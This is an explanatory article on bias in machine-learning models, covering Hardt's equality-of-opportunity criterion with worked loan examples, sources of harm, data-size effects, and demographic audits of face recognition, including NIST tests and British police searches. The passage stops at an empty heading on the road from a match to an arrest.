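# Bias in machine-learning models and Hardt's equality of opportunity

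## How a learned model can disadvantage a group

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from past examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A model can treat one group of people worse than another even if nobody who built it wanted that, a problem usually called algorithmic bias. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) defines the term broadly to include unjust or discriminatory results, as well as inaccuracy, when these fall unevenly by race, gender or some other attribute. Lawyers use the term "protected attribute" for an attribute on which discrimination is forbidden or suspect.

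One of the best-known responses comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In September 2014 he published an essay on why machine learning is not fair by default. In October 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed as a remedy, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, that people who merit a favourable decision should receive it at the same rate in every group. That condition compares a model's mistakes across groups, so it helps to know first how a model reaches a decision and how statisticians count its errors.

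### From examples to a decision

Suppose a bank wants a model to help it approve loans. It starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income, debts and occupation, and a label, which records whether the person repaid. The outcome to be predicted, repayment, is called the target. Training means searching for a formula that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible, usually averaged over all the records. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical team building such a model from 1,000 records. The team trains on 600, uses 100 to choose between versions of the model, and keeps 300 to test the chosen version on new people.

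The finished model is a classifier, which sorts people into classes, here "lend" and "refuse". Usually the model gives each applicant a score, which the bank can read as an estimated probability of repayment. The bank then picks a threshold and lends to everyone who scores above it.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) gives the standard result that a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors if the score is as good as the features allow, and that the threshold should rise if approving a bad applicant costs more than refusing a good one. In lending, it typically costs many times more. The example below uses one half to keep the arithmetic simple.

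### Two hundred applicants

In this made-up example, 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the bank, and the model gives each applicant one of three scores.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 20 | 16 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 60 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

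The score is calibrated within groups, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in either group. Of the people with a score of 80%, exactly 80% repay in both group A and group B, and the other two scores match their repayment rates in the same way. Calibration describes everyone with a given score collectively and guarantees nothing about any one person. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often comes close to calibration within groups with no special effort, as long as the model can detect group membership. It often can, even after someone deletes the protected attribute, because other features reveal the group (redundant encoding).

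The bank now lends to everyone who scores above 50%, which is 70 people in group A and 40 in group B. Five rates describe the result.

| Rate | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of all applicants, how many would repay? | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Acceptance rate | Of all applicants, how many get a loan? | 70 of 100 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| True positive rate | Of those who would repay, how many get a loan? | 54 of 60 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
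| False positive rate | Of those who would default, how many get a loan? | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Positive predictive value | Of those who get a loan, how many repay? | 54 of 70 (77%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

In group B, the true positive rate is a share of the 40 people who would repay, while the positive predictive value is a share of the 40 who got a loan. The two measures are easy to mix up, and in this group they are equal. Technical papers often call the true positive rate "recall" or "sensitivity" and the positive predictive value "precision". The false negative rate, the share of good applicants whom the bank turns away, is 100% minus the true positive rate. The true negative rate, the share of bad applicants whom it turns away, is 100% minus the false positive rate.

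The false negative rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B. Among applicants who would have repaid, those in group B are therefore three times as likely to be refused as those in group A, even though the threshold is the same and the score is calibrated in both groups. This is because 12 of the 40 good borrowers in group B have a score of 20%, compared with 6 of the 60 in group A (see the first table). The features the bank collected don't distinguish these borrowers from likely defaulters.

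The positive predictive values differ too, even though every score means the same thing in both groups. Most of group A's successful applicants have a score of 80%, while group B's are split evenly between 80% and 60%, and a yes-or-no decision discards that information. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) makes the general point that if a score has the same distribution in every group, decisions made with a single threshold do too. The same holds among people with the same true outcome, but a calibrated score does not guarantee decisions with equal positive predictive values.

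The size of a gap also depends on the threshold. If the bank raises its threshold to 70%, it lends only to people with a score of 80%. The true positive rates fall to 48 of 60 (80%) in group A and 16 of 40 (40%) in group B, so the gap between them doubles from 20 points to 40. But the positive predictive value becomes 80% in both groups, so that gap disappears. Someone who reports only one rate at one threshold can make the same score look much better or much worse.

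Demographic parity, the simplest idea of fairness, requires only that groups have equal acceptance rates, so 70% against 40% fails the test badly. It can be checked without knowing who would have repaid. But because it ignores outcomes, a company could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, hire both at the same rate, and pass. *Classification* adds that the second group's recruits would then do worse at work, giving the group a bad track record. In medicine the requirement can be plainly wrong. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that an illness may be more common in one sex, and a doctor has no reason to want a model that predicts it equally often in both.

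A real bank could not fill in these tables, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The 30 refused applicants in group A and 60 in group B leave no repayment record. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call this the problem of selective labels. The bank could extrapolate from the people who got loans, but models can do badly on applicants unlike any they trained on. It could also assume that everyone refused would have defaulted, but Mitchell and colleagues think this is unlikely. True and false positive rates in lending are therefore estimates, and they are least reliable for refused applicants, whom the model may have wronged.

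### When "positive" is bad news

A positive decision is good to receive in the loan example but bad in a fraud check, where it means the model has flagged someone for investigation. Programmers use whichever convention suits them, and even in lending many code default as the positive outcome. *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion, since switching conventions swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

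Which group a model disadvantages can depend on whether a positive prediction helps or harms the person. Suppose the second table described a fraud check, with the same numbers but with "would repay" changed to "committed fraud" and "gets a loan" to "gets flagged". The numbers would be unrealistically high for fraud, but the false positive rate would now be the share of innocent people who are flagged, which is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. In the loan example, group B was worse off in the row that mattered most to honest borrowers, whereas in the fraud check, innocent members of group A face twice the risk of being flagged.

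Hardt, Price and Srebro define equal opportunity as equal true positive rates across groups, where the positive outcome is the "advantaged" one, such as not defaulting on a loan. When a flag harms the person flagged, as in a fraud check, the favourable decision is not to flag, and innocent people are the ones who merit it. Equal opportunity then requires that innocent people be wrongly flagged at the same rate in every group. If fraud is coded as the positive outcome, this means equal false positive rates.

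### Where a gap can start

Suresh and Guttag object to the common explanation that a gap exists because the data were biased. They argue that it treats a dataset as a finished object, when somebody had to decide whom to include, what to record and what to do with the result. The final version of their framework, from 2021, lists seven sources of harm, which roughly follow the stages of a model from the world it describes to its everyday use.

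- Historical bias: the records are accurate, but the society they describe is unequal, and the model carries that inequality forward.
- Representation bias: the training sample has too few people from some group, or unusual ones, and the model works less well for the rest of them.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor proxy for what it stands for, or a poorer one in some groups than in others.
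- Aggregation bias: one model serves several groups although the same feature means different things in each.
- Learning bias: a choice made in training, such as rewarding overall accuracy alone, widens the differences already in the data.
- Evaluation bias: the test data do not resemble the people the model will serve, or an average hides one group's errors.
- Deployment bias: people use the model for something other than the task it was built for, or act on its output in ways that its builders never tested.

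Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that these categories overlap, but distinguishing them is useful because similar gaps can need different remedies. They imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that her training data include too few women who had heart attacks, so she collects more records and retrains the model, which improves. Her colleague is building a model to select laboratory technicians, and it rarely recommends women. He also collects more data, but the results don't change. His labels are ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and if those people marked women down, a larger sample just adds more biased ratings. Collecting more data helps with representation bias, but to address measurement bias he would have to change what he measures.

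The stages also form a loop. A bank that refuses most loan applicants from a neighbourhood collects few repayment records there, and its next model is trained on repayment records from applicants the previous model approved.

### A gap is not yet discrimination

"Bias" has at least three meanings in this field, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs from the true value on average. The *Introduction* to the textbook by Barocas and colleagues gives the example of a shop whose predicted delivery times are always a few hours too early. This kind of bias need not involve social groups. A second meaning is unequal performance. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of 415 papers, calls this "Type I Bias" and includes differences between groups in any measure of performance, such as accuracy or the false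 positive rate. The third meaning is wrongful discrimination, which is a moral or legal judgement about a difference.

The example of the 200 applicants shows how statistical bias, unequal performance and discrimination differ. The score has no statistical bias in either group, because its averages of 60% in group A and 40% in group B match the shares who repay. But its performance is unequal, since the bank approves 90% of good borrowers in one group and 70% in the other, and these figures don't settle whether anyone has suffered discrimination. By contrast, a score that understated everyone's chance of repaying by ten percentage points would be statistically biased, but the bank would make the same decisions if it lowered its threshold by ten points too.

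Whether the score is unbiased depends on what the records count as repayment. Mitchell and colleagues note that some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal institutions, while immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal lending. A bank with such records would underestimate how reliable those applicants are. Its score could still be perfectly calibrated to the recorded label, and none of the five rates would reveal the mistake. Even perfectly accurate records can reflect an unjust situation, which Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias to distinguish it from statistical bias.

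The *Introduction* proposes judging whether a disparity is discriminatory by asking whether it is justified and whether it is harmful. Some disparities are justified. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) gives the example of a health system that directs more resources to patients at higher risk, so groups rightly receive unequal shares. Other disparities do little harm. Few people would object if a retailer's delivery system happened to favour postcodes ending in an odd digit, whereas a pattern that follows race adds to a long history of segregation.

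Grazioso and colleagues explain that under European Union law, too, a statistical disparity does not necessarily amount to discrimination, but it can be enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The organisation must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. US law has a related doctrine, disparate impact, which covers neutral rules that harm one group more than others.

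The rates alone do not show what caused them. *Classification* contrasts a decision maker who holds group membership against applicants out of spite with one whose acceptance rates reflect an inequality that arose elsewhere. Two banks could have the same rates for these two different reasons. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out how each bank gathered its records, why it chose its label, and what its loan officers did with the score.

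## Hardt's 2014 essay on why machine learning is not fair by default

In September 2014 Hardt published *How big data is unfair*, a short essay for non-technical readers. He was responding to the common belief that a computer's decisions are fair because mathematics has nothing to do with skin colour. His example was a Financial Times article on predictive policing in Chicago, in which a former police computer expert said the program had "absolutely nothing to do with race". Hardt argued that several ordinary facts about how models learn push them towards unfairness, so anyone who calls a model fair should explain how they dealt with those facts. He did not claim that machine learning is always unfair.

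The essay explains why machine learning is not fair by default, but it does not define a fair model. Hardt left that question for a future post, although he had already co-written one such definition. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the equal-opportunity criterion two years after the essay.

### An earlier rule: treat similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave that answer in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), published in conference proceedings in 2012. Their main example was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups by browsing history, location and shopping habits. A credit card company used the groups to decide which cards to show first-time visitors, and Dwork and colleagues worried that such a system could steer members of minorities towards worse offers.

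Their rule is that people who are similar for the task at hand should be treated similarly. It requires a number d(x, y) for how different any two people x and y are. The classifier may involve chance, so M(x) stands for the probabilities of each possible decision about x. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest version of D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most ten percentage points. A bank could satisfy the rule by giving everyone the same chance, which would be useless, so the method searches for the classifier that costs the bank least among all those that satisfy it.

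Choosing d is hard because somebody has to decide how similar two applicants from different groups are. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they conceded that justifying it was among the most challenging aspects of their approach. The 2016 criterion relies instead on trustworthy records of who merited the favourable decision.

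### Prejudice in the records

Hardt first argues that a learning algorithm picks up whatever statistical patterns its training data contain, so if the data reflect prejudice against a minority, the model will probably reproduce it. Dwork and colleagues had called deleting the protected attribute "fairness through blindness" and explained that it fails because of redundant encoding, where other data reveal the same information. They cited a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own answer would not have hidden it. Hardt added that inferring absent attributes from present ones is the whole appeal of machine learning.

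In an invented example, a bank has records of 500 past applicants from group A and 500 from group B, all equally creditworthy. Its loan officers approved 60% of group A but only 30% of group B, and didn't consider where anyone lived. The bank trains a model to imitate the officers, after deleting the group column and keeping only the applicant's district.

| District | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Officers approved | Approval rate |
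|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 450 | 50 | 270 + 15 = 285 | 57% |
| South | 50 | 450 | 30 + 135 = 165 | 33% |

The model gives everyone in the north a score of 57% and everyone in the south a score of 33%. With a threshold of 50%, it approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The gap between the groups was 30 points under the officers and is now 80. With the group column left in, the model would have approved all of group A and none of group B, so deleting the column only reduced the gap from 100 points to 80.

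Real data more often contain many weak clues than one strong one. Suppose the two groups are the same size and each of three independent clues points to the right group for 80% of people. When all three agree, as they do for about half of the people, they are right more than 98% of the time.

How much the other features reveal about a protected attribute varies a lot between datasets. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models to predict the protected attribute from the other features in seven datasets. They measured how often a model ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 99.8% for sex in chest X-rays and 93% for sex in census records, but only 69% for race in a dataset of criminal defendants. Hardt's claim that any "sufficiently rich" set of features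 encodes race and gender fits the first two results much better than the third.

Hardt also wrote that there is no principled way to tell when a correlation with a protected attribute becomes worrying. Lenders still face this problem. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, gives the example of the length of a credit history, which helps to predict default but can also reveal age. Lenders typically remove such proxies and lose the predictive information in them. Sharma proposes a test that flags a feature if some range of its values multiplies the odds of belonging to a group by more than a chosen factor, and he suggests adjusting flagged features instead of removing them. But the lender still has to choose the factor, and the test examines one feature at a time. Each of the three clues above multiplies the odds by only 4, so all three would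 pass if the lender chose a factor of 19, even though together they can multiply the odds by 64.

### Fewer records, and patterns that reverse

Hardt's next argument applies even if the records are free of prejudice. Models generally improve with more data, and there is always proportionately less data about a minority, so models tend to be worse for minorities. He noted that this assumes that what the model learns from the majority does not carry over to the minority. If the two groups form one homogeneous population, extra records about either group can improve the model for both.

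Sometimes the pattern a model learns from the majority is the opposite of the one that holds for a minority. Hardt's example is a social network that tries to tell real user names from fake ones. Among white American men, a real name is usually short and common, and a name that nobody else has suggests a fake profile. In some ethnic groups, names are much more diverse, and a long, unique name may well be real.

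In an extreme case, 900 users belong to the majority and 100 to a minority. In the majority, every real account has a common name and every fake one has a rare name. In the minority, the reverse is true. The rule "common means real" classifies all 900 majority users correctly and all 100 minority users incorrectly. The opposite rule misclassifies 900 users, so an algorithm that minimises total error will choose the first.

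Telling the model who belongs to the minority does not solve this if the model is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Let r be 1 for a rare name and m be 1 for a minority user, and let the model call an account real when b + wr + vm is above zero. To get everyone right, it needs

- b > 0 (majority, common name, real)
- b + w < 0 (majority, rare name, fake)
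- b + v < 0 (minority, common name, fake)
- b + w + v > 0 (minority, rare name, real).

Adding the first and last conditions gives 2b + w + v > 0, and adding the middle two gives 2b + w + v < 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy both.

The network could train a separate model for each group, but Hardt saw several obstacles. It would have to use the protected attribute, which some people consider objectionable in itself. Minorities also overlap, and it is not always clear who belongs to which. An algorithm that didn't know the groups would have to learn both rules at once, and Hardt noted that nobody had an efficient method for learning an arbitrary combination of two linear rules. Neural networks and models built from decision trees can represent this kind of reversal, but they still need enough minority examples to find it. Separate models make that shortage worse because each has fewer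 records to learn from. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag tried them in preliminary experiments for *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), error rose in every group for this reason.

### What a 5% error can hide

The essay's last argument is that a model's overall error rate can hide how badly it performs on a minority. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and that a model is right about half of them and about all of the other 900. It makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of only 5%, but its decisions about the minority are no more accurate than coin tosses. A model that misjudged 5 minority members and 45 others would have the same overall error rate. Hardt added that there was no standard way to tell whether an error came from a badly fitting model or from real uncertainty about the outcome.

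Splitting the error by group reveals the problem only if someone picks the right groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested models that detect an enlarged heart and used software to search for groups of patients with unusual error rates. The true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98% across the groups the software found. Among the usual demographic groups, the largest disparity was for Black patients, whose true positive rate was 13 points above average.

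In this essay, Hardt measured fairness by accuracy and called differences in accuracy between groups "a major and underappreciated source of unfairness". The 2016 criterion is more demanding. In the loan example from the previous section, the bank makes the right decision for 78% of group A and 76% of group B, but checking only accuracy would miss the 20-point gap in true positive rates.

Hardt ended the essay by announcing *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a workshop he was organising with Solon Barocas. It took place on 12 December 2014 at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Earlier in the essay, Hardt had praised *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a legal paper by Barocas and Andrew Selbst.

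### When more data helps

The sample-size argument suggests a remedy, which is to collect more data about the minority. Whether this works depends on why the model makes more mistakes about that group. Chen and colleagues split each group's expected error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that would remain even for the best possible model, because the features don't determine the outcome.
- Bias here has nothing to do with prejudice. It is the extra error that comes from using a type of model too rigid for the real pattern.
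- Variance is the error that arises because a model trained on a different sample would have made different predictions.

With suitable weights the three parts add up to the group's error, so the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

More records of the same kind reduce variance but do not reduce noise, so error usually falls along a curve towards a floor. Suppose error equals the floor plus 1/√n, where n is the number of records. A majority with 10,000 records and a floor of 10% has an error of 11%. A minority with the same floor but only 100 records has an error of 20%, and another 9,900 records would close the gap. But a minority with 10,000 records and a floor of 19% also has an error of 20%, and even unlimited records for both groups would leave a gap of nine points. The bank would then need better features or a different type of model. Chen and colleagues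 prove that if the gap comes from noise, closing it requires either new information or accepting worse predictions than the best available ones.

Their experiments include both situations. In one, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, and 18% of the reviews were of books by women. Its average squared error was 0.358 for those books and 0.224 for books by men. The estimated lowest achievable errors were almost identical, so more reviews of women's books could in principle eliminate the gap. In another, a model used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. For cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the researchers estimated that adding more patients would not reduce it. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. The largest group does not always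 have the lowest error. In the hospital data, White patients made up 71% of the sample, but Hispanic patients, at 3%, had the lowest error.

Credit scores have a similar problem on a much larger scale. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million Americans and found that a widely used score predicted default 7% less well for minority mortgage applicants, by a standard measure of ranking accuracy. Training a separate model for each group barely reduced the difference. About half of it came from the limited information in the files, such as few past loans or a short credit history, so adding more people with equally thin files would not fix this. The problem also perpetuates itself, because people who can't borrow can't build a fuller record.

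Researchers disagree about how much a group's share of the training data matters. Rolf and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, called representation "fundamental" to models that work for everyone. Ceccon and colleagues tested this in eight settings by removing the disadvantaged group from the training data but keeping it in the test data. The gap in true positive rates widened significantly in only two settings, both comparing the sexes: from 8 to 21 points in census data and from 1 to 6 points in chest X-rays.

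Hardt's condition about what carries over from the majority may explain why the results differ. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many it had trained on, because colour is irrelevant to the task, but its accuracy on digits above five fell sharply as their share of the training data shrank. In medical images and online comments, a group's share also mattered most when the model represented that group very differently from the rest. For two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by two or three points. Alloula and colleagues caution that they used coarse groups, such as white and non-white, so finer ethnic divisions could still matter.

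Collecting more data often means taking it from another source, which can reduce accuracy for some groups. Irene Chen, the first author of the 2018 paper, studied intensive-care data again with Tan and Shen in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026). They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, the additions improved accuracy for white and Black patients but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Neither choosing the source with the most patients from the target group nor choosing the one with the most similar patients reliably helped that group.

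Adding records also doesn't correct prejudiced labels, the problem Hardt began with. In the census data, Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the women who earned over $50,000 as earning less. The gap in true positive rates rose from 8 to 21 points, the same rise as when they removed every woman from the training data. When they relabelled all of the high-earning women, the gap reached 55 points. Wrong labels generally did the most damage in datasets where other features predicted the protected attribute well, because a model can then learn to apply the false pattern to one group. Ceccon and colleagues therefore suggest that developers with little carefully labelled data about a disadvantaged group save it for testing the model instead of training it.

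## Face recognition: unbalanced data and design choices

Researchers and governments have tested face recognition on different demographic groups more thoroughly than almost any other use of machine learning. The term covers several tasks, and mistakes have different consequences in each.

- Classifying a face means putting it in a category, such as male or female, without identifying anyone. A mistake may offend the person or shut them out of a service.
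- Matching means deciding whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. A missed match locks out the owner, and a false match lets in a stranger.
- Searching means comparing one photo with every photo in a database. When police search for a suspect, a missed match may let an offender go, while a false match can send officers to an innocent person whose photo is in the database.

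### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit that made the subject famous, tested classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. It first examined two photo collections that developers used for testing face software, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection.

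Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces with a six-point scale that dermatologists use for skin type, counting the lightest three types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again in 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

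| Product | Everyone, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The figures show the percentage of people whose sex each product misclassified. The second audit also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, about as badly as the original three had done. Raji and Buolamwini took this as a sign that public criticism had pushed the named companies to improve. Those companies may also have tuned their products to a test they now knew about, since the second audit used the same portraits.

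The cause of the original gaps is less certain. If the companies' training data were as unbalanced as the public test collections, Hardt's argument about sample size would explain much of the gaps, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the training data. The European portraits were generally of higher quality than the African ones, so they checked whether photo quality caused the gaps. The gaps remained when they looked at the South African portraits alone.

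### Thresholds and large databases

Matching software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for two lists. If the score reaches a threshold, the software declares a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 can be strict in one product and lax in another.

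A single threshold can give different error rates in different groups, because two strangers from one group may typically get a higher similarity score than two strangers from another. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute, explains that a system normally uses one threshold because it can't adjust to the person in the photo. This makes it hard in practice to set a separate threshold for each group, the remedy Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed.

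Searching is harder than matching because every photo in the database is another chance to be wrong. If the chance of a false match between two strangers is f, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N strangers produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

Apple puts the chance that a stranger's face will unlock a phone at about one in a million. At that rate, a search of 1,000 people would give a false match about 0.1% of the time, and a search of a million people would do so 63% of the time. Real search software does not always follow this calculation, but larger databases tend to produce more false matches.

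Police can also search with no threshold. The software then returns the most similar faces, perhaps the top eight, for a person to review. If the suspect isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else.

### NIST's tests

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), from NIST, was the first large study of how matching and searching errors vary between groups. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photos. In one-to-one matching, false match rates were often 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Missed matches varied much less. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matter, although NIST did not know what the developers had trained on. In searches of US police photos, African American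 women had the highest false match rates. But NIST reported that some algorithms had no large differences between groups in searches, and that the fairest were among the most accurate.

NIST's current search test uses a database of about 350,000 people from four regions of the world. In the results that its December 2025 guide highlights, one algorithm's false match rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Another highlighted ratio is 19, for West African women. In a third example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women, so the gap between groups can depend heavily on the choice of supplier.

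These ratios also depend on who is in the database. It contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gives the software more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. A rough correction for this reduces their ratio from 200 to about 60. There are fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the same correction raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50.

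One-to-one matching avoids this complication. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) presented one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35, all at the same threshold. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false match rates differ between groups even when every photo is excellent, and one possible cause is that a group was under-represented in the training data. Missed matches depend much more on the photography. Poor lighting can make dark skin too dark to show detail, and a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle.

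### Police searches in Britain

British police make about 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photos. The government commissioned a test of the search software, made by the German company Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photos. The table gives the share of searches for people in the database that found the right person, and the share of searches for people not in it that returned somebody else.

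| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The false match rate for Black people is more than 100 times that for white people at a setting of 0.80, but only about four times at 0.70. However, the difference between the two rates grows from 5 percentage points at 0.80 to 39 at 0.70, so reporting only the ratio would make the laxer setting look fairer. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because the margin of error on the white rate is as large as the rate itself. At 0.80, the rate is 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference that a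 breakdown by ethnicity alone would hide.

At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the software misses 13% of the Black people, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people who are in the database.

The mix of people police search for also affects who is falsely matched. The Laboratory calculated who would be wrongly put at the top of the list of matches, at a threshold of 0.70, if searches followed the ethnic and sex profile of arrests. Black women made up 9% of these people, compared with 37% when each group had the same number of searches. The Laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Even so, Black people made up about 10% of the arrests here but 25% of the people wrongly put at the top. The test database had equal numbers of white, Black and Asian photos, so the shares would be different with the real database. The real database is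 also about 100 times larger, which probably means more false matches at any given threshold.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) attributed the problem to "a limited set of circumstances". It also reported that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the table above, the software reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that officials had known about the bias for more than a year. Police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce it, then reversed the decision after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been false, but a force that counts leads cannot easily tell how many.

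The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only a week before the results came out. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO audited several police forces in 2026. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says Essex Police had already paused its live cameras, which scan passers-by, over possible accuracy and bias problems. In August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, the ICO found that forces complied with the rules less well when searching stored photos than when using live cameras, and told them to check for bias.

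On 4 November 2026 the government promised a new law, independent bias testing and a watchdog that could go to court to stop a police force using facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) added that a replacement search algorithm would be available to forces from 2027, more than a year after the Laboratory's report.

### Smaller models and worse photos

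A developer can also create a gap after training, without changing the data. Companies often compress a model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. One method, pruning, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, on the assumption that they contribute little. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested how pruning affects a model that classifies people in photos as blond or not blond. They used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photos with labels for features such as hair colour.

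Hooker and colleagues found that compressing the model barely changed its overall accuracy, but the added errors fell disproportionately on rare kinds of face. They trained many compressed and uncompressed models and picked out the photos on which the two sets typically disagreed. Uncommon attributes appeared far more often in these photos than in the whole collection. Blond men, for instance, make up only 0.85% of the training photos, so a compressed model could get a further third of them wrong and lose less than 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy.

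Whether compression causes this depends on how much a developer compresses a model and how carefully. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) compressed some models by removing more than 90% of their weights, without losing accuracy or adding much bias. They trained for a relatively long time, which improved accuracy and reduced bias. When they removed more weights, bias increased and the models' outputs became less certain.

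A blurred or dark photo makes software miss people, but it can also produce false matches. Grother showed that a face only 32 pixels by 24 can get a high similarity score with a stranger's, and that false matches also increase as the head turns away from the camera. He advises keeping such images out of the software. The British test used sharp photos, including selfies, whereas police often start with security footage. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or lead. This can happen because the photo is poor or because the suspect isn't in the database.

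### From a match to an arrest

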